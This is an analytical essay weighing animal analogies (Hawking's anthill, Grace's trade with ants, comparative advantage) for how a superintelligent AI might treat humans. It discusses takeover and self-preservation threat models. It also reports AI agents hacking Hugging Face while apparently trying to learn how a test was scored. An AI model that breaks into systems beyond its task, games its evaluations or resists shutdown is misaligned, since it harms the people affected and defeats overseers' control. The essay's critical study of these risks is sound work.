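# Ants, gorillas and chimpanzees as comparisons for humans facing superintelligence

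## What the animal comparisons are meant to show

People who warn about artificial intelligence often argue that a superintelligent machine would be to humans what humans now are to ants, gorillas or chimpanzees. The physicist Stephen Hawking used an anthill to argue that such a machine could destroy people without malice. The computer scientist Stuart Russell coined the term "gorilla problem" for the difficulty of keeping control over something more intelligent than oneself. Writers mostly use the chimpanzee to convey how little humans might understand of such a machine. Critics reply that no animal ever built, trained or sold the species that came to dominate it, and that the comparisons frighten people more than they inform them.

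Writers use these similar-sounding comparisons to make different claims. Judging them requires knowing a few terms from the debate about AI and being careful about what an analogy can prove.

### Superintelligence, misalignment and instrumental convergence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). A chess program that beats every human at chess is not superintelligent, because it cannot do anything else. A superintelligent system would beat the best lawyers at law, the best generals at strategy, and the best people at nearly every other mental task. The idea is older than the word, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that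 such a machine would also be better than people at designing machines, so each generation could build a more intelligent one and leave human intelligence far behind.

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from what the people it affects want. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, illustrates this with the genie who grants three wishes, where the third wish is always used to undo the first two. The genie need not be wicked, because it grants the wishes as worded and the wording leaves something out. Russell's worry is about machines that pursue a fixed objective which their designers specified incompletely. Suppose the owner of a video site tells a system to maximise the hours people spend watching. The system succeeds, and the viewers stop sleeping. Russell insists that such a failure doesn't require the machine to become conscious or invent purposes of its own, since humans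 would have given it the objective.

Instrumental convergence is meant to explain why a machine with an odd but harmless-sounding goal would get in anybody's way, which misalignment alone does not explain. It is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. For example, a system built to prove theorems and one built to run a shipping line could both do more with extra computing power, and neither could do anything once its operators switched it off. The physicist Aguirre (2025) relies on similar reasoning in *Keep the Future Human* when he writes that superhuman AI would have every incentive to improve itself further unless somebody specifically prevented it.

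The thesis is about what would be useful to an agent that pursues a goal single-mindedly. It does not address whether the AI systems people build will be such agents, and an animal comparison cannot show this either.

### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy starts from a familiar case, the source, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target, by carrying over a relation. In the ant comparison, the claim is that the machine would be to the human, in some respect, what the human is to the ant, and the speaker must say in which respect. The source and target always differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant. A difference breaks the analogy only if it affects the reason the relation held in the source.

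Suppose a supermarket is about to open across the road from a baker's shop. In the next town, a bakery closed a year after a supermarket arrived. The next town is the source of the analogy, the baker's own street is the target, and the relation is that a large shop with cheap bread draws away the customers a small shop depends on. The other baker had red hair, which is irrelevant. He also owed the bank a lot of money, which may be relevant because the debt could be why he did not survive one bad year. If the first baker sells mostly to restaurants, the analogy is much weaker, because the supermarket is not competing for those customers.

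The baker's friends can use this story in different ways. One of them may tell it only to illustrate her claim that a competitor can ruin you without bearing you a grudge. An illustration doesn't have to prove anything, so the story could be made up. If it fits badly, she can replace it without weakening her claim, which depends only on the reasons she has for it elsewhere.

Suppose the baker says that no supermarket could ever put a good bakery out of business. One real case is enough to refute him, provided the bakery was good, because it shows that this can happen.

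A single example does not show that an outcome is likely. To predict that a bakery will close by next summer, a friend would need to know how many bakeries have faced a new supermarket, how many of them closed, and whether this bakery resembles the ones that did. She could infer almost nothing about the odds from one closure.

These uses are easy to confuse. People harm ants without hating them, which shows that harm need not come from hatred, and I doubt anyone has a good answer to that. The claim that a superintelligence would *probably* harm people is about likelihood, and the comparisons are weak evidence for it. We know of only one species that came to dominate all the others, and its treatment of them runs from extermination to veterinary care. The analogy could also fail because people design AI systems, whereas gorillas had no part in designing humans. Russell thinks people could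 design machines to remain uncertain about what humans want, and that such machines would have reason to let humans switch them off. It is uncertain whether anyone will manage this.

People who use the comparisons can fairly reply that they meant them only as illustrations, and that their argument rests on misalignment and instrumental convergence. If so, flaws in the comparisons do not weaken the argument, but the comparisons also do not make it more probable.

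### Motive, gap and power

The comparisons can differ in the motive the speaker gives the stronger party, the size of the gap in ability they imply, and what the speaker assumes gave the stronger party its power.

The main contrast in motive is between indifference and hostility. Indifference means giving another being's welfare no weight, so that harm to it comes as a side effect or a means to something else. Hostility means wanting the other being harmed, defeated or dominated. A farmer who poisons rats to save his grain counts as indifferent, even though he kills them deliberately, because he would be just as pleased if they left by themselves. A man who sets his dog on them for fun is hostile. A third motive is care, which gives the weaker being's welfare some weight of its own, as pet owners and park rangers do. Some warnings leave the motive open. Aguirre writes of superhuman AI that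 "perhaps it would treat us well, perhaps not", and he is alarmed that the decision would no longer be ours.

Ants and chimpanzees are both less intelligent than humans, but most people would rather be to a machine what a chimpanzee is to a human than what an ant is. Comparing the sizes of these gaps implies a common scale of intelligence, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is one. They use the term "linear model of intelligence" for the assumption that all minds can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They point out that putting a number on general intelligence would require listing every type of task, deciding how much each type counts, scoring a mind on all of them and combining the scores. For any formula that did this, another formula, about as plausible, would give a very different answer. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at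 some things and prone to errors that few people would make.

Russell also rejects a single scale for AI. He points out that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember, and he concludes that AI will not overtake human intelligence at any single moment. He does not find this reassuring, because he expects that by the time AI systems are competent in all areas, computers' advantages in speed and memory will already have put them far ahead of people in many.

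I think Russell is right that the worry survives the objection. Bears have a far better sense of smell than humans, but this has not protected them from us. A being can get its way without being better at everything, as long as it is better at what decides the conflict. The objection does weaken any precise version of the comparisons, such as the claim that a machine would be exactly as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

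That leaves power, which is distinct from intelligence. Russell defines it, for the kind of machine he is discussing, as "the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others". His definition does not include intelligence, and in large organisations the cleverest person does not always prevail. Still, the two are easy to confuse. According to Aguirre, every company and country in the race to build advanced AI believes that intelligence equals power. The animal comparisons usually depend on a similar belief about the past, that humans control the fate of other species because humans are cleverer.

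There are rival explanations. Humans also cooperate in huge numbers, and they inherit tools and knowledge that no individual could have invented alone. If these did most of the work, then a machine that merely outsmarted each person would lack part of what made humans dominant. (It might, of course, acquire that part too. A program can be copied, and it can learn from what humans have written down.)

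### Wells's ants and Turing's pig

The ant comparison predates computers. It appears in H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898), in which Martians invade England with machines that no army can stop. On the first pages, the narrator describes the Martians' minds as being "to our minds as ours are to those of the beasts that perish". Late in the book, an artilleryman who has given up on the war tells him, "It never was a war, any more than there's war between man and ants." He explains that ants build their cities and fight their own wars until people want them out of the way.

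So far the comparison describes indifference, but the artilleryman goes on to call humans "eatable ants". He foresees the Martians keeping people in cages, fattening and breeding them, making pets of a few and training others to hunt the rest. Within one conversation, his picture of humanity shifts from ants to cattle to dogs, and the Martians' motive changes each time. He also notices a difference that undermines the ant analogy, which is that ants might survive because they are small, while human civilisation is too bulky to hide. He thinks people are beaten because they do not know enough, not just because the Martians are more intelligent, and that they might one day learn to work a Martian fighting machine and turn it on its makers.

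Wells soon makes the man ridiculous. He has spent a week on a tunnel that the narrator could have dug in a day, and he prefers champagne and cards to digging. This discredits his plans for resistance more than his comparison, which the narrator cannot answer. The Martians' enormous advantage in intellect does not protect them from bacteria, which finally kill them because their bodies have no defence.

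In his BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May 1951, Alan Turing deals with the rational objections to thinking machines and then turns to people who simply dislike the idea. He says that such a machine might think better than we do, and that even if we kept control by cutting its power when needed, our species would feel "greatly humbled". He compares this with the possibility that we might be "superseded by the pig or the rat". The quotations come from his script because no recording survives, according to the mathematics site The Aperiodical.

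In Turing's remark, the pig and the rat stand for the machine, an inferior that overtakes us, whereas the gorilla in the gorilla problem stands for humans. Turing says hardly anyone disputes that another species could in theory surpass us, but people do not worry about it because pigs and rats have lived beside us for so long without getting much cleverer. He says that if machines surpass us at all, they will almost certainly do so within the next thousand years, while the animals would need several million.

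Turing's remark about the pig and the rat is about humans losing first place. He gives the pig no motive and does not say what it would do with us. He classed the fear of losing first place among irrational arguments, and he seems to have found human pride on the subject rather funny. In another talk of 1951, which Russell quotes, he went further and expected machines at some stage "to take control". Russell believes that Turing was thinking of machines with misaligned objectives. He may be right, though Turing does not mention objectives in the remark about the pig and the rat.

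## Hawking's anthill and harm without malice

Turing never said what the pig would do with us once it had overtaken us. Stephen Hawking addressed that question for machines with his anthill comparison, which he gave in reply to a teacher who asked what to tell students about evil robots.

The exchange took place on the discussion site Reddit, which announced in July 2015 that Hawking would take questions from the public. His answers to nine questions appeared on 8 October, according to Quartz's *Stephen Hawking*. He selected words on a computer screen at about 15 a minute, and UPI (2015) reported that the replies took him weeks.

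The physicist Max Tegmark (2015) reprinted the teacher's question in full in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. The teacher gave classes on AI and robotics, which always led to what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation". In these conversations, the teacher argued that the media exaggerate, because software has no motives or evil morality and merely optimises a function that people wrote. The teacher saw the real danger as "edge case unpredictability", meaning that complicated code does odd things in situations its programmers never thought of. The question to Hawking was whether this view was naive and whether he could agree with it.

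Hawking replied that the media do often misrepresent what people like him say. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. A superintelligent system would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and we would be in trouble if they were not aligned with ours. "You're probably not an evil ant-hater who steps on ants out of malice," he added, but if you run a hydroelectric green energy project and there is an anthill in the region you are about to flood, "too bad for the ants". He hoped humanity would not end up in the ants' position and asked the teacher to get students thinking about how to make AI beneficial.

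Hawking and the teacher agree about evil robots, but they disagree about the danger more than Hawking's friendly tone suggests. The teacher worries about a program that goes wrong in an unusual case, which better testing would help with, while Hawking worries about a program that works. Better testing wouldn't remove that danger, just as testing the dam more thoroughly wouldn't save the ants.

### What Hawking argues and what he assumes

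Hawking puts the reader in charge of a hydroelectric green energy project, which most of his readers would approve of. The person who drowns the ants is therefore decent and is doing something useful. The drowning is a side effect, since the dam would produce just as much electricity if no ants lived there.

For the ants to drown, several things must be true:

- The project and the ants need the same piece of land.
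- The builder has the power to flood it, whatever the ants do.
- The ants' welfare counts for nothing with the builder, or for very little.
- Sparing the ants would cost the builder something.

Let *H* be the ants' loss, *w* the weight the builder gives that loss, and *C* the sacrifice needed to spare them. The builder floods the valley when *wH* is less than *C*. For an indifferent builder, *w* is zero, so even an afternoon's work with a shovel is enough reason not to spare the ants. A hostile builder has a negative *w* and would flood the anthill even if sparing it required no sacrifice. A builder who cares a little might have somebody do the afternoon's work but would not give up the dam.

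Hawking argues only that hatred isn't on the list of conditions, and one believable case is enough to show this. He assumes the rest. He places the anthill in the valley, so the conflict over land is there from the start, and he puts the reader in charge, which settles who has the power. He relies on readers to know from their own habits that ants count for almost nothing. He doesn't mention how hard it would be to move them.

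Tegmark adds some detail in a spoken version of the story, which he told in an interview, Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. In this version, the builder discovers the anthill just before turning on the water and floods it anyway, so ignorance can't be the explanation. It is also very late to change the plans, so any way of sparing the ants other than moving them would be expensive.

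Hawking does give a reason, apart from the anthill image, to think the machine would have the power. He says that a superintelligent system would be extremely good at achieving its goals, which is close to true by definition. He gives no such reason to think its goals would be misaligned, and writes only "if" in the same sentence. Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, argues for more of the case in a list of bad arguments about AI that he wanted people to drop. He evidently did not think the ant comparison was enough to make the whole case, because he uses it only against the argument that AI is not intrinsically malevolent. He answers the argument that machines can't control humans by pointing out that we control tigers because we are smarter than they are, and the argument that machines have no goals by pointing out that people program many AI systems to have them.

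### Why the goals would collide

Goals can differ without conflicting. A man who collects stamps and a neighbour who breeds tulips may live side by side for forty years without a quarrel. A machine's goals could likewise be misaligned with ours and never require anything we have. Hawking's example assumes a conflict by placing the anthill in the valley to be flooded, so applying it to AI requires a reason to expect that a machine's goals would conflict with ours. People who warn about AI usually offer instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals tend to need many of the same resources, just as the two neighbours might bid for the same garden shed.

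Hawking made this argument later in the same session, when a reader asked whether an AI would have the drive to survive that evolution gave to living things. He answered that a designed AI could in principle have any goals. But he cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for the view that an extremely intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources, whatever its other goals. He added that this could cause problems for the humans who lost those resources.

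A biologist objected that species compete for resources because they evolved through billions of years of selection for reproduction, and asked why anyone should expect AI, which nobody has bred this way, to take over anything. Hawking agreed that we should not assume an AI would have the goals of an evolved creature, then repeated his answer about Omohundro word for word. The reply was fair, if limited, because Omohundro's argument does not depend on evolution. Resources are useful to an agent whether or not its ancestors had to fight for them.

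Hawking's comparison leaves open how much a superintelligent machine would take, and from whom. A contributor to *help me to understand ai alignment*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that we have not killed all the ants and adds, "We haven't even tried." A dam floods only one valley, and most human projects don't affect most ants, which still live nearly everywhere people do. A machine with its own use for land and electricity might likewise leave most of humanity unaffected, just as a reservoir doesn't affect ants on the far side of the mountain.

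One reply is that a machine's goal may have no end point, whereas human builders stop when the dam is finished. If somebody tells a system to make as much of something as possible, more land and electricity will always help. Ilya Sutskever, one of the leading scientists behind ChatGPT, thought it pretty likely that solar panels and data centres would cover the entire surface of the Earth, which would leave no place untouched. But the anthill comparison doesn't support this forecast about what future systems will pursue and how far they will get.

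Another reply is that people can interfere with a machine, whereas ants can do nothing about a dam. A system with a reason to keep running would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Any harm would then be deliberate but still without hatred, as when a farmer poisons rats to save his grain. In one respect people would be worse off than the ants, because moving out of the way would not help. Hawking mentions the drive to survive in his answer about Omohundro, but nothing in the anthill story corresponds to it.

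The objection about the untouched ants therefore shows that the anthill alone doesn't establish that a misaligned machine would kill everybody. It is a weaker objection to the argument from instrumental convergence, but defenders of that argument have to explain separately why the machine's demands would be so large, or why people would be a threat to it.

### Hawking's snails

Hawking also mentioned snails in the session, and the remark is easily confused with the one about ants. A reader asked whether a creature could be more intelligent than its creator. Hawking said it clearly could, since we are smarter than our ape-like ancestors and Einstein was smarter than his parents. He then made much the same argument as I. J. Good about machines that design better machines, and said the result might be machines "whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails".

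Hawking's snail remark is about the size of the capability gap. He does not say how the machines would treat us, and we could not infer this from the size of the gap, since some gardeners poison the snails in their lettuce beds while other people keep snails in aquariums.

Hawking's anthill comparison is about motive, and it depends more on a difference in power than on one in intelligence. Governments have flooded inhabited valleys to make reservoirs. The villagers were as intelligent as the engineers but had no way to stop the flooding. When they received warning and compensation, it was because they mattered to the people in charge or could make trouble for them.

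So a reader can accept what Hawking says about the ants while thinking an intelligence explosion is fantasy, or can expect machines far more intelligent than us and believe they will be kind. Quartz printed the remarks under separate questions, as Hawking had written them.

### Hawking's wording and Tegmark's

Hawking's passage closely resembles one in Tegmark's *Let's Get Prepared!*, his reply to a question that the website Edge put to a number of thinkers in 2015. Tegmark wrote that humans don't generally hate ants, but that if we want to build a hydroelectric dam and there is an anthill there, "too bad for the ants". Hawking's answer also has the dam, the anthill and the closing phrase. Tegmark's version is probably the older of the two. The Edge page gives only the year, but Tegmark describes the Future of Life Institute, which he led and which works on the risks of powerful technologies,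 as newly formed, and he complains about the press reaction to its open letter on AI. One of Hawking's questioners, by contrast, referred to an open letter from "earlier this year" that Hawking had signed.

The origin of the sentence about the ant-hater is harder to trace. It is not in Tegmark's reply to Edge, but it is in the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The passage there is almost identical to Hawking's, except that it has "malevolence" where he wrote "malice" and "we have a problem" where he wrote "we're in trouble". The page is undated, so it is unclear which version came first. Tegmark used the sentence again, without the word "evil", in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and said in a video for the site Big Think that we should worry about "not malice but competence".

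Hawking sat on the institute's scientific advisory board, so either he or Tegmark could have borrowed from the other, or somebody at the institute could have drafted the wording for both. It is still unclear who wrote it first. That matters little for the argument, but Hawking and Tegmark did not come up with the anthill independently, so the number of famous people who have used the image should carry less weight.

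The passage reappears nearly word for word in Hawking's posthumous book *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), which the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* quotes. In the book he also warns that AI could develop "a will of its own" in conflict with ours. The teacher on Reddit, who had denied that software has motives at all, might have objected to this. The anthill comparison doesn't depend on AI having a will of its own, because the ants drown whether the builder chose the project freely or is following orders.

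### Harris, Musk and Sutskever

In his 2016 TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris replaces the dam with a building like the one he was speaking in. He says we don't hate ants and sometimes take pains not to harm them, for instance by stepping over them on the sidewalk. But when their presence "seriously conflicts" with one of our goals, "we annihilate them without a qualm". He worries that machines could treat us with "similar disregard".

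The people in Harris's comparison step over ants, so they care about them a little, but a large enough goal overrides that care. This is probably a more accurate description of people than Hawking's. It also leaves some room for hope, since a machine that usually took care not to harm us would be far better than one that never did.

Harris himself doesn't leave much room for hope. Just before he mentions the ants, he says that "the slightest divergence" between the machines' goals and ours could destroy us, because they would be so much more competent than us. His example does not support this, because the people in it kill ants only when the conflict is serious. He later challenges anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible to reject one of three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that we will keep improving our machines, and that humans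 are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. A person could accept all three and still ask why the machine would disregard us.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, uses a road in his version of the story. Fox Business' *Elon Musk* quotes him from the 2018 documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* as saying that an AI with a goal would destroy humanity "as a matter of course" if humanity was in the way, just as road builders destroy an anthill without hating it. Tegmark appears in the same film, according to GeekWire's *Elon Musk in "Do You Trust This Computer?"*. Musk adds that the AI wouldn't even think about it, whereas the builder in Tegmark's spoken version finds the anthill and has to decide what to do.

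Picciano, in *Elon Musk Podcast*, reproduces a conversation in which the journalist Kara Swisher reminds Musk that he once expected AI to treat us like house cats and only later switched to anthills. The cat comparison is much milder, because people take care of their cats. Musk replied that he had only wanted to show that AI "does not need to hate us to destroy us", and said, "It's a risk not a prediction." This is the most careful statement about the image from anyone in this group, whereas Harris told his audience that his scenario was likely to occur.

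Sutskever made the comparison with animals in general. He was speaking to the film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei for her documentary *iHuman*, in interviews she filmed between 2016 and 2019, according to a description from *The Guardian* that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. He says that people do not hate animals and are very fond of them, but when they want a road from one city to another, "we are not asking the animals for permission". They build the road because it matters to them. He expects that, by default, truly autonomous AI systems acting on their own behalf would treat humans the same way.

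Sutskever's version is in some ways the most disturbing, because his road builders like the animals but build the road anyway, since nobody gives the animals a say in where it goes. Hawking's reader can at least think that the ants would have been safe if the builder had liked them. Sutskever's version is milder than Harris's, though, since a highway leaves most of the animals alive. Sutskever did not think this outcome was inevitable, and in the same interviews he stressed how important it would be to program the first such systems with the right beliefs and desires.

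### Whether present systems show harm without malice

All these speakers were imagining machines that did not exist. By 2026 AI systems had done real damage that nobody had asked them to do, so researchers could look for the builder's motive in actual behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research nonprofit METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how a test was scored.

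If that is right, the agents treated the company roughly as the builder treated the valley. They broke in because they had a use for what was there, and they needed no grudge to do it. The incident is reasonable evidence against the view that software must turn evil before it can do harm on its own initiative.

The incident is weak evidence about superintelligence. The agents were far from superintelligent, and Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* explains that OpenAI had set them to work on a hacking test with reduced safeguards. Systems told to look for security holes are more likely than most to find one in the wrong place. The agents also lacked the builder's power, because people noticed the attack and could switch them off. A single incident cannot show how often such incidents will happen, or whether a more capable system would have the same motives.

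Even the finding about motive is uncertain. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the hacking. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, takes the incident much more seriously as a warning. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late. She expects capabilities to advance extremely rapidly, and if she is right, the agents' lack of power is only temporary. That would be a reason to worry even if the agents had no malice.

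## The claim that humans do not trade with ants

In Hawking's example, the dam builder never considers trading with the ants. People who warn about AI have turned this into a stock reply, "We don't trade with ants," to the suggestion that a powerful AI might trade with humans instead of killing them. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, examined this reply in a January 2023 essay, asking why humans don't trade with ants and whether the reason would apply to AI.

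The reply presumably means that ants are too small and stupid to have anything to offer, and that if they did have something, we could just take it. Grace thinks this is broadly wrong because it treats trade as a swap of existing objects. People also pay for work, and an ant's work is hard to steal. She points out that force only lets us kill the ants and take their dirt and the tiny mouthfuls of our food they were eating.

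She suggests many jobs ants could do for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, checking walls for smoke, carrying glue into cracks, and digging tunnels for garden pipes. Farmers have used ants against pests since about the year 400. Ants could also leave our kitchens when asked, so we wouldn't have to kill them.

### What a colony could earn

Grace then estimates whether ants' work would be worth enough to feed them. Her figures are rough guesses, some of them from websites she doesn't vouch for. If an ant eats about 2 mg a day, a million ants need about 2 kg of food a day, which costs around $3 if the food is sugar. Foraging ants usually collect more than they eat, so just enough food to live on might not draw them away from foraging, and she guesses a wage of $5 a day for the whole colony.

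She bases her estimate of the work on meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a bandicoot, a small marsupial weighing 1.5 kg, it moves about 70 g a day. She reckons the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a 50 g bread roll, so a colony could keep the floor clean for about $5 a day. Light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour in the United States.

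The figures don't fit together well. Ants that eat 2 kg a day and clear 70 g of crumbs would receive nearly thirty times as much food as they pick up. Perhaps the colony that strips a bandicoot is much smaller than a million ants and would need less food, or a million ants could clean far more than one floor. Either correction makes the ants better value, so the mismatch doesn't weaken her argument. It matters more that she compares the ants with a human cleaner rather than a machine, which might do the job for less than either.

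Still, she seems right that ants could do some jobs for less than we would gladly give them. She argues that we don't trade with them because we can't communicate what we want or what we would give in return. Ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory to keep a promise for even five minutes. But very little communication would be enough to start trading. If ants could understand that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house at once, both sides would gain.

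This obstacle would not exist between AI and humans, who can talk to each other. Grace anticipates the objection that a superintelligence would find it as hard to communicate with us as we do with ants, because we couldn't grasp most of its concepts. She answers that the two could make a useful deal without the superintelligence's most difficult ideas. People would easily understand, for example, an instruction to go somewhere else and live.

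That example shows how little some of these trades might offer us if we were in the ants' place. A person told to move or die has been threatened, even if moving is better than dying. The trade also works only where killing is a nuisance, as it is with ants in a kitchen, where we would gain something if they left by themselves. In Hawking's valley, the water drowns the ants with no extra effort from the builder, and an indifferent builder would have no reason to warn them even if they could understand him.

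Grace does not conclude that people would be safe. She concedes that humans may end up less useful to AI than ants could be to us, because ants can do many things that we can't, whereas AI may one day do everything we can. She adds that AI might become very powerful well before then, so people would keep a range of niche uses for a while. She also partly accepts that a creature nobody can talk to is one kind of useless creature, in which case our treatment of ants would still show how the powerful treat the useless. She objects that people who use the comparison imagine the details wrongly, even if their conclusion is correct.

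### Dogs, slaves and monkeys

Humans communicate with some animals without trading with them, which is a serious difficulty for Grace's explanation. A sheepdog understands commands and rewards, and its work is valuable, but the farmer decides what it eats, where it sleeps and whether it has puppies, and the dog can't offer its services to another farm. People also spent thousands of years breeding wolves into animals that like to obey. A trading partner would probably have refused this, but people didn't need the wolves' agreement. Horses understood their riders well enough, but they had no say in what happened to them when cars arrived.

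In a long discussion of *We don't trade with ants* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lorenzo Buonanno relayed the point that slave owners did not trade with slaves. This is harder for Grace to answer than the case of dogs, because owners and slaves could discuss anything. Owners did not need to offer acceptable terms because they could force slaves to work.

Grace can fairly reply that people can communicate with dogs only in very limited ways. An owner might want to give a dog treats in exchange for not eating deer droppings, which can lead to large veterinary bills, but cannot explain the offer. With better communication, owners and dogs would make more such trades, and some dogs would be better off.

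Another reader in the same discussion, Robin, mentioned the monkeys in Bali that steal tourists' belongings and exchange them for snacks. The monkeys can bargain with no language beyond gestures because they hold something the tourist wants and can't easily grab. Communication makes a bargain possible, but what the weaker party gets from it depends on what it can withhold. A sheepdog rarely has anything comparable to withhold, and a slave who withheld work risked a beating.

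### Comparative advantage

Many people who hope for trade with AI rely on a theory from economics called comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century. According to the theory, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, as long as they differ in what they must give up to produce each thing. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with a human and an AI that both want hamburgers and cat videos. Each needs a certain amount of energy to make them:

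| | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The AI is 2,000 times more efficient at making hamburgers and 500 times more efficient at making videos. But the human gives up only one hamburger to make a video, while the AI gives up four, so any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers per video leaves both better off. At a rate of two, the human spends 10,000 joules on a video and receives two hamburgers that would have taken 20,000 joules to make. The AI spends 10 joules on the hamburgers and receives a video that would have taken it 20.

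So being worse than an AI at everything does not by itself make people useless to it. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, argues that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AIs. Humans can therefore specialise and trade with AIs, the essay concludes, and are unlikely to become obsolete as workers the way horses did.

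But the gains from trade may be too small to live on. In the example, the AI will never trade more than 20 joules' worth of its own effort for a video, because it can make one itself with that much. The human needs 10,000 joules to make the same video. This is fine as long as he already owns the energy. If he has to buy it in a market where the AI is also bidding, he will need 10,000 joules to make something he can exchange for 20 at most. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, another post on the same forum, explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximise output, but does not guarantee that the market wage will cover what people need.

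Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, makes this point with horses in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He argues that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour continues to exist, but a horse's work may be worth less than the hay it eats.

Yudkowsky also doubts that people would have anything to sell. He imagines superintelligences that surround the Sun with solar collectors, and people who hope to trade with them for a gap that lets sunlight reach the Earth. The light through that gap would be about the same share of the Sun's output as $77 is of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Yudkowsky compares the plan to selling Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Even if Arnault valued the cookie at more than $77, he wouldn't pay that much when he could buy one for less elsewhere.

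An AI that was good enough at engineering could build machines to do everything we might do for it, and do it more cheaply. In the discussion of Grace's essay, Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that flesh-and-blood humans are the best possible equipment for extremely few goals. He thought an AI that kept people only for their usefulness would inevitably phase them out. This is a weakness in the ant comparison as Grace develops it. Ants would be valuable to us partly because we can't build robots that small and cheap, but a superintelligence might have no such difficulty in replacing us.

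A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a LessWrong post about Yudkowsky's argument, argued that an AI might leave Earth's sunlight to us, even though it could use it more productively, if doing so would take it away from more valuable work. This is correct economics, and it would protect people while the AI was short of time and machinery, but much less once machines could build more machines to do the extra work.

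### Trade when one side can take everything

In the hamburger example, the AI saves 10 joules by buying a video instead of making one. If it took the 10,000 joules the human would have spent on the video, it could make 500 videos. Theft is therefore worth a thousand times as much to it as trade. If failure meant only losing the trade, the AI would do better to attempt theft whenever its chance of success was above one in a thousand. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* says that it might try with a one in fifty thousand chance, but that figure seems to leave out the lost trade. With either figure, people need some other protection before they can count on trade, such as an AI that doesn't want to steal or one that expects to lose heavily if it tries.

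Strong countries usually trade with weak ones instead of invading them. The same post explains that this is because most of a country's value lies in its population and infrastructure, which an invader must win over or rebuild. War also damages the attacker, and the public may refuse to support it. These reasons would only partly apply to AI. If an AI wanted our skill, it would have to keep us alive and reasonably cooperative, but it could use our land and sunlight without our cooperation.

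*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's theory assumes each side is free to refuse to trade and be left alone. Without that freedom, there is no guarantee that both sides will do better than they would have done on their own. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal trade cloth and wine, and either could instead make both at home. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he should still put each country to the work it is relatively best at, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend entirely on what he wanted. Horses likewise never agreed to trade with their owners and could not opt out, so the theory never applied to them and their fate doesn't refute it.

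The same post corrects Yudkowsky, who had written that Ricardo's law doesn't imply that Europe can become "selfishly wealthier" by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land. The law does imply this if the alternative is to have no dealings with them at all. But it doesn't imply that peaceful trade would make Europe richer than conquest. Yudkowsky's underlying point, that the land may have been worth more to Europeans than anything its inhabitants could sell them, still holds.

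Some people who use this example go further and wrongly claim that Europeans hardly traded with Native Americans. Europeans bought furs and deerskins from them over a wide area and a long period. Wampum, beads that Native Americans made from shells, was for a time legal money in Massachusetts, and settlers bought large tracts of land. Defenders of the claim answer that this trade was minor compared with what Europeans stole. They may be right, but the extent of the trade makes the history a more worrying precedent, because Europeans traded with Native Americans for generations while dispossessing them.

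A likely explanation is that colonists respected their partners' property mainly while they needed those partners or were too weak to fight them. The case can't show what superior intelligence does, since the two sides were equally intelligent. They differed in power, and that difference changed over time.

### Trade while AI still needs people

An AI might likewise trade while it was weak and stop when it was strong. In the discussion of Grace's essay, a reader called Teddy_ objected that AI currently depends on humans for everything it does, and that nobody had explained to him how it would escape this dependence. People build the chips and run the power stations, so for now they can withhold much of what AI needs.

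Bensinger thinks that any AI strong enough to take control would also be strong enough to gain by phasing humans out. Grace's essay suggests that an AI could become powerful before it could do every human job. For instance, it might gain power through exceptional hacking ability while still needing people to repair its machines. It would then have a reason to keep those people alive, though it might be able to make them work by threatening them instead of paying them.

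People could try to use their present advantage to bargain, helping an AI now in return for a promise of land and sunlight later. The AI would have to keep its promise after it stopped needing us, when we could no longer punish it for cheating, so we would need to know beforehand whether it was sincere. If we could read an AI's intentions that reliably, we might do better to use that skill to build one that didn't want to cheat us.

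## Russell's gorilla problem and the second species argument

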